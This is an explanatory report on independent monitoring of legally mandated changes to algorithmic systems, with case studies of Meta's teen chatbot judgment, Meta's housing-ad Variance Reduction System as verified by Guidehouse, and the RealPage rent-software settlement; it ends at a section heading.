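# Independent monitoring of mandated changes to AI systems

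## What a mandated change to an AI system is, and who checks it

In August 2026 a state judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots. The New Mexico Courts' *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court* (2026; FOFCOL means "findings of fact and conclusions of law") requires Meta to report on its own compliance twice a year for five years. This self-reporting raises the question of how anyone outside the company could know whether it had obeyed.

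Courts and regulators now order changes to advertising algorithms, pricing models and chatbots, which raises the question of who checks that the company has made them. Under independent monitoring, a person or body outside the company examines the system and reports on what the company has done. Alternatively, the company may report on itself, as Meta must in New Mexico, where the judge declined the state's request for a monitor. The party that won the case may also look for breaches and go back to court with whatever it finds. But a company has an interest in giving itself a good report, and its opponent usually cannot see inside the system.

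### Orders, choices and audits

A mandated change is a modification to an AI system required by a court judgment, a settlement entered by a court or a regulator's order. The New Mexico order is a judgment issued after a trial in which a judge heard the evidence, found against the company and decided what it had to do.

A consent decree, or consent judgment, is an agreement that the two sides negotiate and a court then enters as its own order. The Justice Department's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) distinguishes it from an ordinary settlement by what happens after a breach. If a party breaks an ordinary settlement, the other side has to sue for breach of contract, whereas under a consent decree it can ask the judge to hold that party in contempt of court. The review deals with American state and local governments, but the distinction also applies to companies.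 Meta is now also bound by a consent judgment with a group of state attorneys general, which a federal judge in Oakland signed twenty days after the New Mexico judgment, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

A regulator's order comes from an agency acting under statutory powers. The European Commission took a step towards one in July 2026, when it issued preliminary findings that the design of Instagram and Facebook breaches the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. These findings do not yet oblige Meta to change anything (PPC Land, *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, 2026). An agency's settlement of a case also counts as a regulator's order unless a court enters it.

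A change is mandated when the company has lost the right to reverse it alone, so a change that began voluntarily can become mandated later. Meta introduced its Teen Accounts, which have stricter default settings for under-18s, in September 2024 without a court order. The New Mexico judgment requires the company to keep them and bars it from weakening the protections unless the state agrees in writing or the court permits it. The consent judgment has a similar effect. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) contrasts that judgment's legally binding restrictions with changes left to company policy. Some orders require no new engineering, and the monitor's job is to check that existing protections have not been removed.

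Monitoring also differs from routine auditing of AI developers, although the techniques overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit does not require an earlier finding or allegation of wrongdoing. A monitor checks the company against the text of a particular order, and a bad result can return the company to court.

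In the Justice Department's review, a monitor is any third party whose job is to monitor compliance, whether the agreement calls that person a "monitor", a "trustee", an "auditor" or something else. "Monitor" is the general word for all of them. The titles are not used consistently, and an "auditor" under one order may have wider powers than a "monitor" under another, so the person's powers have to be checked in the order itself.

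### Implementation, effect and merits

A monitor may have to answer up to three questions about a mandated change, each requiring different evidence. In an implementation review, the monitor checks whether the company made the change as ordered. In an effect review, the monitor checks whether the change produces the result the court or regulator wanted, and what else it alters. In a merits review, the monitor judges whether anyone should have imposed the change at all, or in this form.

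A mandated change can pass implementation review but fail effect review. Suppose that a company sells a model that ranks job applicants, and a court finds it biased against women, who make up 40 per cent of qualified applicants but only 25 per cent of the model's shortlists. The court orders the company to remove applicants' sex and first names from the data that the model receives. A monitor reads the code, inspects the incoming data and confirms that both fields are gone, so the change passes implementation review. Six months later, women make up only 27 per cent of the shortlists, so the change fails effect review. The model still receives career breaks, sports clubs and the names of single-sex schools, which carry much of the information that the company deleted.

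The monitor might then discover that the bias came from the training examples, such as the ratings that managers gave to past employees. Deleting two fields was unlikely to fix that, and the court should have ordered the company to retrain the model on better examples. This conclusion concerns the merits of the order, and the implementation review would not have led to it.

The order could instead have required women's share of the shortlist to come within three percentage points of their share of qualified applicants. A measurable quantity with a threshold that counts as meeting the order is called a compliance metric. With this metric, much of the effect review would have been arithmetic. But the company could also have aimed for the threshold rather than fairness. It could have met the threshold by adding women at the bottom of every shortlist, where few employers look, without getting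 any more women hired.

American police reform has long dealt with the gap between making a required change and achieving its purpose. The federal consent decree on Cleveland's police, as quoted on the City of Cleveland's *Monitoring Team* page, requires the monitor to assess both whether the city has carried out the requirements and "whether this implementation is resulting in constitutional and effective policing". (The city and the Justice Department have since asked the court to end the decree, according to Signal Cleveland's *After more than a decade, have Cleveland police earned a reprieve*.) In *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees*, a guide for new monitors, Barge, Friedman and McGough explain that a decree typically ends only after data prove that its requirements have gone "from paper to practice" and the improvement has lasted for a further period.

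Proving that mandated changes work can take a long time. The Baltimore police decree dates from January 2017. Almost eight years later, the Baltimore Consent Decree Monitoring Team's *Tenth Semiannual Report* (2024) found that the department had completed nearly all the required foundational reforms in policy, training and operations, but was still working to prove that they resulted in constitutional policing on the street. A monitor responsible only for checking implementation might have finished much earlier. The Meta consent judgment also covers both implementation and results, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement Forcing Meta to Redesign Instagram* (2026). An independent auditor and the states will check that the changes are in place and "working as intended".

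The Justice Department's review describes monitors as neutral arbiters of compliance with a decree, which leaves the courts to judge whether the decree is wise. Meta told reporters that it would appeal the New Mexico ruling, according to KANW (2026), and appeal judges will hear any argument that the judge ordered the wrong things. This division is sensible because a monitor who could rewrite the order would have a judge's power without a judge's accountability. The drawback is that a monitor may learn that an ordered change does no good, or does harm, and have no mandate to say so.

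Compulsory psychiatric treatment is a useful comparison because it is also imposed by one party and reviewed by an outsider, sometimes on its merits. Detention also needs outside scrutiny, and the American Bar Association has urged governments to set up public bodies, independent of the prison authorities, that regularly inspect places of detention and report publicly.

### Access, reporting, powers and frequency

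Two monitors answering the same question can be in very different positions, mostly because of four features of the monitoring design. The first is access, meaning what the monitor may see and test. A monitor with the least access sees only what any customer sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that most third-party assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. A monitor with somewhat more access receives figures that the company has calculated. With better access, it gets the underlying records and can recalculate the figures itself. Beyond that, it may also have access to the code, the trained model and the employees who maintain it. The American Bar Association's *Standards Relating to Monitoring*, written for juvenile justice, aim to guarantee monitors access to information and to combine outside monitoring with self-monitoring. That combination suits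 AI, since no outsider could collect all the data alone.

Reporting covers who receives the findings and how much of them the public can read. The Justice Department's review recommends that monitors of public bodies publish their plans, methods, bills and regular assessments. A company has stronger grounds for secrecy than a police force, because a full report may reveal trade secrets or ways to get around a safeguard. The Meta consent judgment falls between full publication and secrecy. According to JURIST, the auditor answers to a committee of state attorneys general, and the public gets summaries.

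A monitor's powers are what the monitor can do about a failure. Some monitors can only describe it, others can recommend a remedy that the company is free to decline, and a few can withhold an approval the company needs to proceed. Cleveland's monitor falls between the last two, recommending that the court approve or reject new policies and training, with the judge making the decision. Under a consent decree, the court keeps the power to punish, whatever powers the monitor has.

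Frequency is how often the monitor checks, and for how many years. A single inspection can establish whether a company has deleted a file, but not whether a chatbot will behave months later. Long monitorships have their own problems, mainly cost and drift. In *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Announces Results of Monitor Review* (2021), the Justice Department promised that future decrees with state and local bodies would include a hearing after no more than five years, where the jurisdiction could show its progress and, if possible, ask to end the decree.

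Monitoring doesn't help much if the monitor has a reason to please somebody. Independence depends on who selects the monitor and who pays, and these can be different parties. Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico asked for a monitor whom the court would appoint and Meta would fund entirely. In police cases, the two sides usually interview candidates and try to agree on a recommendation, and the court approves the choice.

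Payment can bias a monitor in either direction. One who bills by the hour earns more if the company is never quite found compliant. The Justice Department worried about this in 2021 and recommended an annual cap on fees, fixed terms that a judge may renew after an evaluation, and a rule that nobody should lead two monitoring teams at once. Fee caps do not address the opposite bias, in which a monitor who hopes for later work from the company, or from others like it, gains by finding that the company has complied. The American Bar Association's standards for monitors, quoted in JD Supra's *Mikhail Gordon on Aspects of Monitorships*, count "the prospect of future engagement" among the threats to a monitor's judgment.

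### Why a model is harder to check than a factory filter

The judge in New Mexico compared Meta's platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. He said a monitor would usually measure the pollution in the air and report whether it was within satisfactory levels. An inspector checking a factory's filter does roughly this when he puts a probe in the chimney and compares the concentration with the legal limit. The procedure works because the filter behaves much the same from one hour to the next, stays where the owner installed it and discharges into air that anyone can sample, but an AI system generally has none of these properties.

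Most chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can draw a harmless reply one day and a forbidden one the next. Their replies also depend on what people type, and some people will try to defeat the safeguard, which the New Mexico judge thought entirely foreseeable. A monitor can therefore only estimate how often the system fails, using a sample of conversations, and no sample can prove that the rate is zero. Yet an order to "prohibit and prevent" a kind of conversation, read literally, requires a rate of zero. If the order doesn't set a tolerable rate, the monitor has to choose one. The judge objected to this when he refused to appoint a monitor who would decide what level of each pollutant was satisfactory.

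Companies also update their models often. Fitting a new filter to a chimney requires a visit from engineers, but a company can replace a model overnight. It can also keep the model and change the instructions, safety filters or age estimates used with it. Any of these updates may unintentionally undo a mandated change. A monitor's finding applies to the system as it was on the day of the test, and how long the finding stays valid depends on the company's release schedule. Frequent testing therefore matters more for chatbots than for chimneys, and monitors need notice of updates as well as scheduled visits.

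A monitor can observe a factory's smoke from outside, but the record of what a teenager and a chatbot wrote to each other normally stays in the teenager's account and on the company's servers. To count the forbidden conversations, a monitor needs the company's logs, and to know which of them involved a minor, it also needs the company's estimate of each user's age. That estimate can be wrong, and a monitor who relies on it will miss a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. Access to the records therefore solves only part of the problem.

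A monitor with good access may still test the wrong system. If a company supplies a copy of its system, the copy may run a different version of the model or lack a filter that the live service has. The tester's location can also matter. The New Mexico order on chatbots protects users in New Mexico, so a tester in Texas may be using a system that Meta is free to leave unchanged. Testers can avoid the company's copy by opening accounts under invented identities, but the company can close those accounts. Fortune reported that New Mexico asked the court to have undercover accounts on Meta's platform reinstated.

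Volkswagen exploited the same weakness when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for an AI system is to test the live service without warning, from accounts the company cannot distinguish from its customers' accounts.

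## Meta's housing ads: a reviewer who recalculated the figures

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults living near a town, but Meta's software selects which of those adults see the ad. It predicts who is likely to respond, and as a result it can show the ad mostly to men, or mostly to white people, when the landlord asked for neither. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) summarises earlier audits that found this pattern in housing and job ads aimed at demographically balanced audiences.

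Meta had already agreed, in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, to limit the targeting options open to housing advertisers. Under the settlement, it also replaced Lookalike, a tool for building audiences, with Special Ad Audience, which found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Sapiezynski and colleagues later audited both tools and found that the demographic bias persisted, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) recount in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

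Separately, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated Meta, charged it with discrimination and referred the case to the Justice Department. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022, alleging that the algorithms choosing who received housing ads relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. On 27 June a federal court in New York approved the settlement and entered a final judgment, which gave the agreement the force of a court order. These dates come from the Justice Department's public history of the lawsuit, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

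Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. It also had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and build a system to make the people who saw a housing ad more similar, in sex and estimated race, to the people eligible to see it. The two sides left the targets for later negotiation and agreed on them in January 2023, and the court adopted them as an order. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

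### How the system steers an ad

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) starts from the eligible audience. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, the October 2024 report by the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, defines this as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. Meta weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that period, so someone who saw 600 counts three times as much as someone who saw 200. Meta can't keep the full list because of data storage limits, so it draws a sample, normally of 6,000 people, for each day the ad runs.

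The actual audience is the eligible people who see the ad. VRS is meant to give it the same proportions of men and women, and of four racial groups, as the weighted sample. The benchmark is therefore the audience the advertiser targeted, which may differ from the town's population. If the landlord's targeting already favours white users, the system reproduces that skew.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It keeps no record of race, so it estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that combines a person's surname with the area where they live. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 per cent are African American, and that an African American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a particular ZIP code. Among people with that surname in that ZIP code, the ratio of white people to African Americans would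 then be 60 to 120, so each person would have a two in three chance of being African American. Meta uses a threshold of 50 per cent, so it would count them all as African American and be wrong about one in three.

Meta then adds random noise to the racial totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work back from a total to an individual. A true count of 212 Hispanic impressions might enter the calculation as 207 or 219. Imana and colleagues object that Meta did not disclose the strength of the noise in its documentation or to the reviewer. But Guidehouse says that the January 2023 agreement on the targets defines the noise settings, so the reviewer may know more about them than the public does.

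The steering happens in an automatic auction. Whenever Meta can show a user an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete on their total value, which Imana and colleagues give as:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. VRS multiplies the bid by a number that rises or falls while the ad runs. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.1. Its total value is 0.3, so it loses to a rival ad worth 0.35. If women have seen too little of the ad so far, VRS might multiply the bid by 1.5 for a user whose profile suggests that showing her the ad would narrow the gap. The housing ad's total value then rises to 0.4, and it wins.

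The model that chooses the multiplier receives the latest noisy measurement of the gap and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid will help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that, if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the demographic attributes directly.

### One ad and one reporting period

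Guidehouse's reports call the gap "Variance", which here has nothing to do with the statistical quantity of that name. It is the distance between the distribution of an ad's potential impressions and the distribution of its actual impressions, and Guidehouse calculates it separately for sex and for estimated race. An impression is one showing of an ad. The potential impressions are all the ads that the eligible audience saw in the previous thirty days, and the actual impressions are the showings of the ad in question. For sex, the formula is:

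Variance = ( |potential share of men − actual share of men| + |potential share of women − actual share of women| ) ÷ 2

For race, Guidehouse adds up the differences for four groups (White, Hispanic, African American and Other) and again divides by two. The result is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match.

Suppose Meta shows an ad 1,500 times. Men account for 60 per cent of its potential impressions and 52 per cent of its actual ones, while women account for 40 and 48 per cent. Both differences are 8 points, so the Variance for sex is 8 per cent. By race, the potential shares are 60 per cent White, 18 Hispanic, 14 African American and 8 Other, while the actual shares are 71, 12, 8 and 9. The differences of 11, 6, 6 and 1 add up to 24 points, and half of that gives a Variance of 12 per cent. Matching the eligible audience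 by race would mean moving 180 of the 1,500 impressions to Hispanic and African American users.

Coverage is the percentage of housing ads whose Variance is at or below a threshold. The agreement uses thresholds of 10 and 5 per cent. The ad above passes for sex at 10 per cent, fails for sex at 5 per cent and fails for race at both. From May to August 2024, Coverage for race at the 10 per cent threshold was 85.5 per cent among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, above the 81 per cent the order required.

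The targets rose in three stages during 2023, and the last stage applied until the end of the settlement's term.

| Ads counted | Variance threshold | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| | Race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| | Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
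| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| | Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| | Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

No single ad has to be balanced. Even at the final stage, almost one in five ads may exceed the looser threshold for race by any amount.

Ads with fewer than 300 impressions do not count towards the targets. During 2023 Meta also left out any ad that did not start and finish within the same four-month reporting period. From 2024 it counted every ad that finished within the period, whenever it had started. The calculations also leave out some impressions from the ads that do count. The calculation for sex omits users who have not stated that they are male or female. The calculation for race omits users whose area Meta cannot estimate, users in areas with fewer than 100 adults, and audiences of fewer than ten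 people.

### What Guidehouse did

Meta proposed the reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, and pays it. The Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months, Meta had to send Guidehouse a compliance report, and Guidehouse had to verify that Meta had met the targets. The court kept the final say over any dispute, Marketing Dive reported. Meta will also help select the auditor for its 2026 settlement over teenage users, together with a committee of states, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026).

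Guidehouse could not obtain real data on individual users and impressions, so it first tested Meta's calculation on synthetic data. For the October 2024 report, it created 10 million synthetic users, each with a surname, an area and a sex, and assigned them to 10,000 synthetic housing ads over ten days. Meta ran its sampling process on this data and returned 30 samples for each ad. Guidehouse drew 30 random samples of its own, and both companies estimated the users' race using BISG.

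The samples matched the population closely. Women made up 56.66 per cent of the full synthetic audience, of Meta's samples and of Guidehouse's samples. Sampling shifted Coverage slightly. For race at the 5 per cent threshold, Coverage was 53.48 per cent in the full data and 52.87 per cent in Meta's samples, so in this case sampling made Meta's performance look slightly worse than it was.

In the second step, Guidehouse used data from real ads. Meta supplied a table with one row per ad, listing its dates, its potential and actual impressions by sex and estimated race, and the Variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the Variance from the impressions, calculated Coverage, and compared the result with Meta's figure and the target.

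The table below combines the October report with Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports of March and June 2024.

| Ads counted | Variance threshold | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| | Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| | Race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
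| | Race, 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| | Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| | Race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| | Race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in all three periods. Its narrowest margin was 1.2 percentage points, for race in late 2023, and its margins on race had widened by the summer of 2024. Guidehouse's figure differed from Meta's by 0.0 per cent in all 24 comparisons.

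The reviews also uncovered some faults. While investigating the results of the synthetic test, Meta found that its live software was returning smaller samples than it should. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, about one sample in ten contained less than three-quarters of the users requested. Meta replaced the software on 16 January 2024. It also found that the synthetic test had used samples of 5,000 people, while the live system's target was 6,000, so Guidehouse had been testing a slightly different set-up from the one in use.

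The June report disclosed another error. Meta had omitted some ads from its figures that advertisers had marked as both housing and another category, such as credit. Guidehouse recalculated Coverage with these ads included, and Meta still passed.

In October Guidehouse addressed the remaining doubts by counting as a failure every ad with an undersized sample or a large mismatch between its impression counts for sex and for race. The largest effect was on race at the 10 per cent threshold, where Coverage for ads with at least 300 impressions fell from 83.8 to 83.0 per cent, still above the target of 80.1. This was a sensible way to handle known gaps in the data, and it makes the finding of compliance more reliable than the recalculation alone would.

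### What the recalculation could not show

A difference of zero is expected when two firms apply the same formula to the same table. It rules out arithmetic errors and a false headline figure, but not errors in the table itself. If Meta had miscounted the women who saw an ad, Guidehouse would have started from the same miscount. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had no privileged access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads, so it had little means of checking the impressions independently. The synthetic test partly addresses this problem by showing that Meta's method works on known data. But Meta ran its own part of that test, and the method could still receive bad data about real users.

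Errors in estimating race are harder to deal with because they affect the metric itself. Suppose that an ad's potential impressions are half African American and half white, but 65 per cent of its actual impressions go to white users. The true Variance is 15 per cent. If BISG assigns one in five people from each group to the other, the potential impressions still appear evenly split, but the actual ones appear to be 59 per cent white, and the measured Variance is 9 per cent. The ad passes the 10 per cent threshold when it should have failed. Guidehouse found that Variance and Coverage were sensitive to the BISG threshold, and it accepted Meta's 50 per cent because academics, industry and regulators commonly use it. That is a defensible reason for the choice, but it isn't evidence of how many ads pass by mistake.

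Guidehouse considered the privacy noise less important. Noise pushes some ads over a threshold and others under it, so it would inflate Coverage if more ads sat just above the threshold than just below. Guidehouse checked the summer of 2024 and found more just below it. It also noted that Meta raises negative counts to zero after adding noise, which can shrink the measured Variance for ads with few impressions, but it judged this practice reasonable. Imana and colleagues are more worried about outside scrutiny, because if a reviewer ran its own test ads and got different results from Meta, the company could attribute the difference to the noise.

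Even with perfect data, Meta could meet the targets without doing much for the people the settlement was meant to help. The formula counts impressions, so showing an ad many times to one person counts the same as showing it once to each of many people. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an algorithm shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the Variance for sex is zero.

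Coverage also gives every ad the same weight, whether Meta showed it 1,000 times or a million. The order allows 19 per cent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions to exceed the 10 per cent limit for race. Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 American political ads as a stand-in for housing ads and calculated that the ads over the limit would account for 78.9 per cent of all impressions if they were the ones shown most, compared with 19 per cent if they were a random selection.

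This calculation covers what the order allows, and Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does it. Guidehouse's figures offer some reassurance, since Coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. But the group above 1,000 still includes both modest and enormous campaigns. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for ads of different sizes, and suggest that the reviewer compare the sizes of ads that pass and ads that fail. Guidehouse could have made a rough comparison from the table it already had.

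A third way to meet the targets is to show an ad to fewer people in the overrepresented group. If 600 men and 400 women see an ad aimed at an evenly split audience, Meta can close the gap by showing it to 200 fewer men, without reaching any more women. The targets set no minimum for the number of people reached.

### The same ad with and without the system

Imana and colleagues tested whether this levelling down happens in practice, using only tools that Meta offers to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once undeclared. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers chose other products whose audiences they thought might skew: a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

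Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter register, which records sex and race, and each contained 30,000 people, split equally between Black and white men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports the media market where they live. The researchers therefore took the Black voters from some markets and the white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location. Testing six ads for race and for sex on three audiences each produced 36 pairs.

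The system reduced Variance. In the race tests, all 18 ads exceeded 10 per cent without the system but came in below 10 per cent with it, 15 of them below 5. There was less room for improvement in the sex tests, where 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5 per cent without the system.

Switching on VRS also reduced reach, the number of different people shown an ad, by 9.82 per cent on average, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 per cent. On a fixed budget these are nearly the same finding, since an advertiser who reaches a tenth fewer people for $20 pays about 11 per cent more for each person.

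Imana and colleagues found that in four of the six pairs that used the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell sharply and the other's did not rise to match. In this test, Meta narrowed the gap mainly by reducing exposure rather than increasing it.

The evidence has limits. Outsiders cannot see the benchmark that Meta uses, so the researchers estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with VRS switched on, which is somewhat circular because it assumes that VRS works. The share of each group that Meta had matched to real accounts came out almost the same, which supports the estimate. The researchers also had to run the two versions of each ad on different audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so competition from other advertisers may account for some of the differences between them. Finally, they relied on public statements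 by Meta and the Justice Department to assume that the housing label switches on VRS and has no other effect on delivery. If it does have another effect, the results would wrongly include that effect as part of VRS's.

None of these problems would easily explain why racial Variance fell in all 18 pairs. The levelling-down finding is weaker because it rests on six pairs of one hair-product ad.

Lower reach was probably avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, the researchers split the $20 equally between four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. However, someone must sort people by race and sex before showing them an ad, which VRS was built to avoid. Imana and colleagues do not present the method as a finished solution, but it suggests that the settlement's goal did not require Meta's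 design or the resulting loss of reach.

Whether the mandated change worked depends on its purpose. If fewer men and fewer women see a housing ad, in the right proportions, the change has achieved equal treatment but has not shown more housing opportunities to people who had been missing them. Guidehouse did not have to choose between these purposes, because its mandate was to verify the agreed metrics, and Meta sent it no information on costs.

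The Justice Department described success mainly in terms of Variance. In a January 2023 release, which STL.News republished as *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, it concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" the differences between eligible and actual audiences. Guidehouse's figures and the academic test both support that prediction. In the same release, Kristen Clarke, then head of the department's Civil Rights Division, promised to ensure that the system "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery". Her promise set a higher standard than the targets, which allow many ads to remain above the thresholds.

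### Ads without a binding target

Roy Austin, a vice president and deputy general counsel at Meta, said that approaches to algorithmic fairness were still evolving but that the company could not wait for consensus, according to HousingWire's *Meta rolls out new system to address housing ad discrimination*. He also announced that Meta would extend VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover.

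Imana and colleagues tested this voluntary extension with the hair-product ad. Without VRS, Black users made up 60 to 65 per cent of the audience. When the researchers declared the ad as housing, the share fell to 43 or 44 per cent, close to the estimated benchmark of 42 per cent. When they declared it as employment or credit, the share was 55 to 60 per cent and the Variance stayed above 10 per cent. The test used one ad on three audiences, but the result suggests that Meta applied the system much less strongly where no order set a target.

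The housing targets applied only for the settlement's term, which was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended the term, Meta no longer has an agreed level of Coverage to meet for housing ads, just as it has none for job and credit ads. The Justice Department last updated its history of the case in January 2025, so the page does not record how the oversight ended or whether Meta still runs the system on housing ads. The page lists five Guidehouse reports, and the four-monthly schedule would have produced about five more by the end of the term. An outsider could still test whether the system is working by repeating the paired ads, at $40 a pair.

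## RealPage and the deletion orders: checking what a model was trained on

Guidehouse could compare Meta's results with numbers in the court's order. The federal settlement with RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, mainly restricts the data that RealPage may use and sets no targets for rents. The monitor therefore has to establish what data a model was trained on, and can learn very little about that from a recommended rent of, say, $2,150.

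The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private details of their leases, and that its software used those details to advise all of them. They also objected to features that favoured high rents. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a filing that explains the settlement to the public, describes a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling": the software would not recommend a rent below a minimum derived from competitors' rents, but it could go above the corresponding maximum.

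RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement by 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). When the Justice Department (2026) filed a settlement with another defendant in July, it described the RealPage judgment as entered.

The monitor's identity is unclear. The judgment leaves the choice for later, and WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, which covered the approval, doesn't name anyone. The monitor has probably not written a report yet. The monitor has 30 days after appointment to propose a work plan, RealPage then has 14 days to comment, and the first report is due six months after the department approves the plan. If the court appointed someone as soon as it approved the settlement, that report would be due around the turn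 of the year.

### Running the software and training it

The settlement has different rules for runtime operation, when the software produces a price for a particular building, and model training, the earlier analysis of data to create or adjust the models behind that price. RealPage's AI Revenue Management product has three such models. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment. The other two predict whether an existing tenant will renew, one before the landlord has approved a renewal offer and one after.

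Suppose a landlord in Denver asks the software to recommend a rent. At runtime, the software is allowed to use the landlord's own leases and publicly advertised rents, but not what the building across the street charges after private discounts. However, the renewal model may have learned how tenants react to a 5 per cent increase from thousands of old leases, including that building's. The competitor's data would then still influence the recommendation, through a general rule about tenants.

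This is a compromise, because the department's stated principle is that firms should not set prices using insight from their competitors' confidential data. A model trained on such data provides that insight, though in a diluted and dated form.

The runtime ban also has exceptions. If a new building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data. Those data must come from outside the building's metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same data for competing buildings within one area. It may also make limited use of market surveys it conducted before 30 September 2024.

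The definitions also leave the monitor with the question of what the software may do if a landlord phones a rival building, learns about its private discounts and types them in. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) does not include what users enter themselves in the data it bans at runtime. A separate clause stops RealPage from passing these entries on to other landlords, but neither clause clearly stops the software from using them to price the building of the landlord who typed them in. The department explains that each recommendation will rest only on the owner's own data and public data, which would rule this out, but the text is harder to read that way. This matters for a RealPage product called Lease Rent Options, which relies on manual entries. According to the department, those entries have included confidential information in the past.

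### When an active lease counts as inactive

RealPage may train its models on competitors' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. Whether a lease is active normally depends on the end date the property manager entered. But if RealPage trains on a copy of its database that is at least 16 months old when the model goes into use, every lease in the copy counts as inactive.

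The department chose 16 months because 12 months is the most common lease length and only about 7 per cent of leases run longer. The table shows how the rules apply to four leases, assuming that RealPage copied its database on the day each lease began and that no tenant left early.

| Length of lease | Age of the copy when the model goes into use | Still in force? | May RealPage train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
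| 12 months | 11 months | Yes | No |
| 12 months | 13 months | No | Yes |
| 15 months | 14 months | Yes | No |
| 18 months | 17 months | Yes | Yes, under the 16-month rule |

The last lease has a month left to run, and a competitor is still charging that rent today. A monitor who searched the training data for leases still in force would find this lease and might report a breach, even though RealPage had complied.

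The harm is probably small, because only leases longer than 16 months can get through, and a rent agreed 17 months ago is a poor guide to what a landlord would ask from a new tenant. In return, the rule makes the monitor's job much easier. The monitor needs to know only when RealPage copied the database and when it put the model into use. Otherwise, the monitor would have to rely on the end date of every lease, as typed in by thousands of property managers.

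The 12-month rule is less clear, because the judgment does not specify when the data's age should be measured. Data that were 11 months old when training began could be 12 months old by the time the model went live. Ideally, the monitor would settle this in the work plan, before anyone has a stake in the answer.

### How a monitor could check the limits

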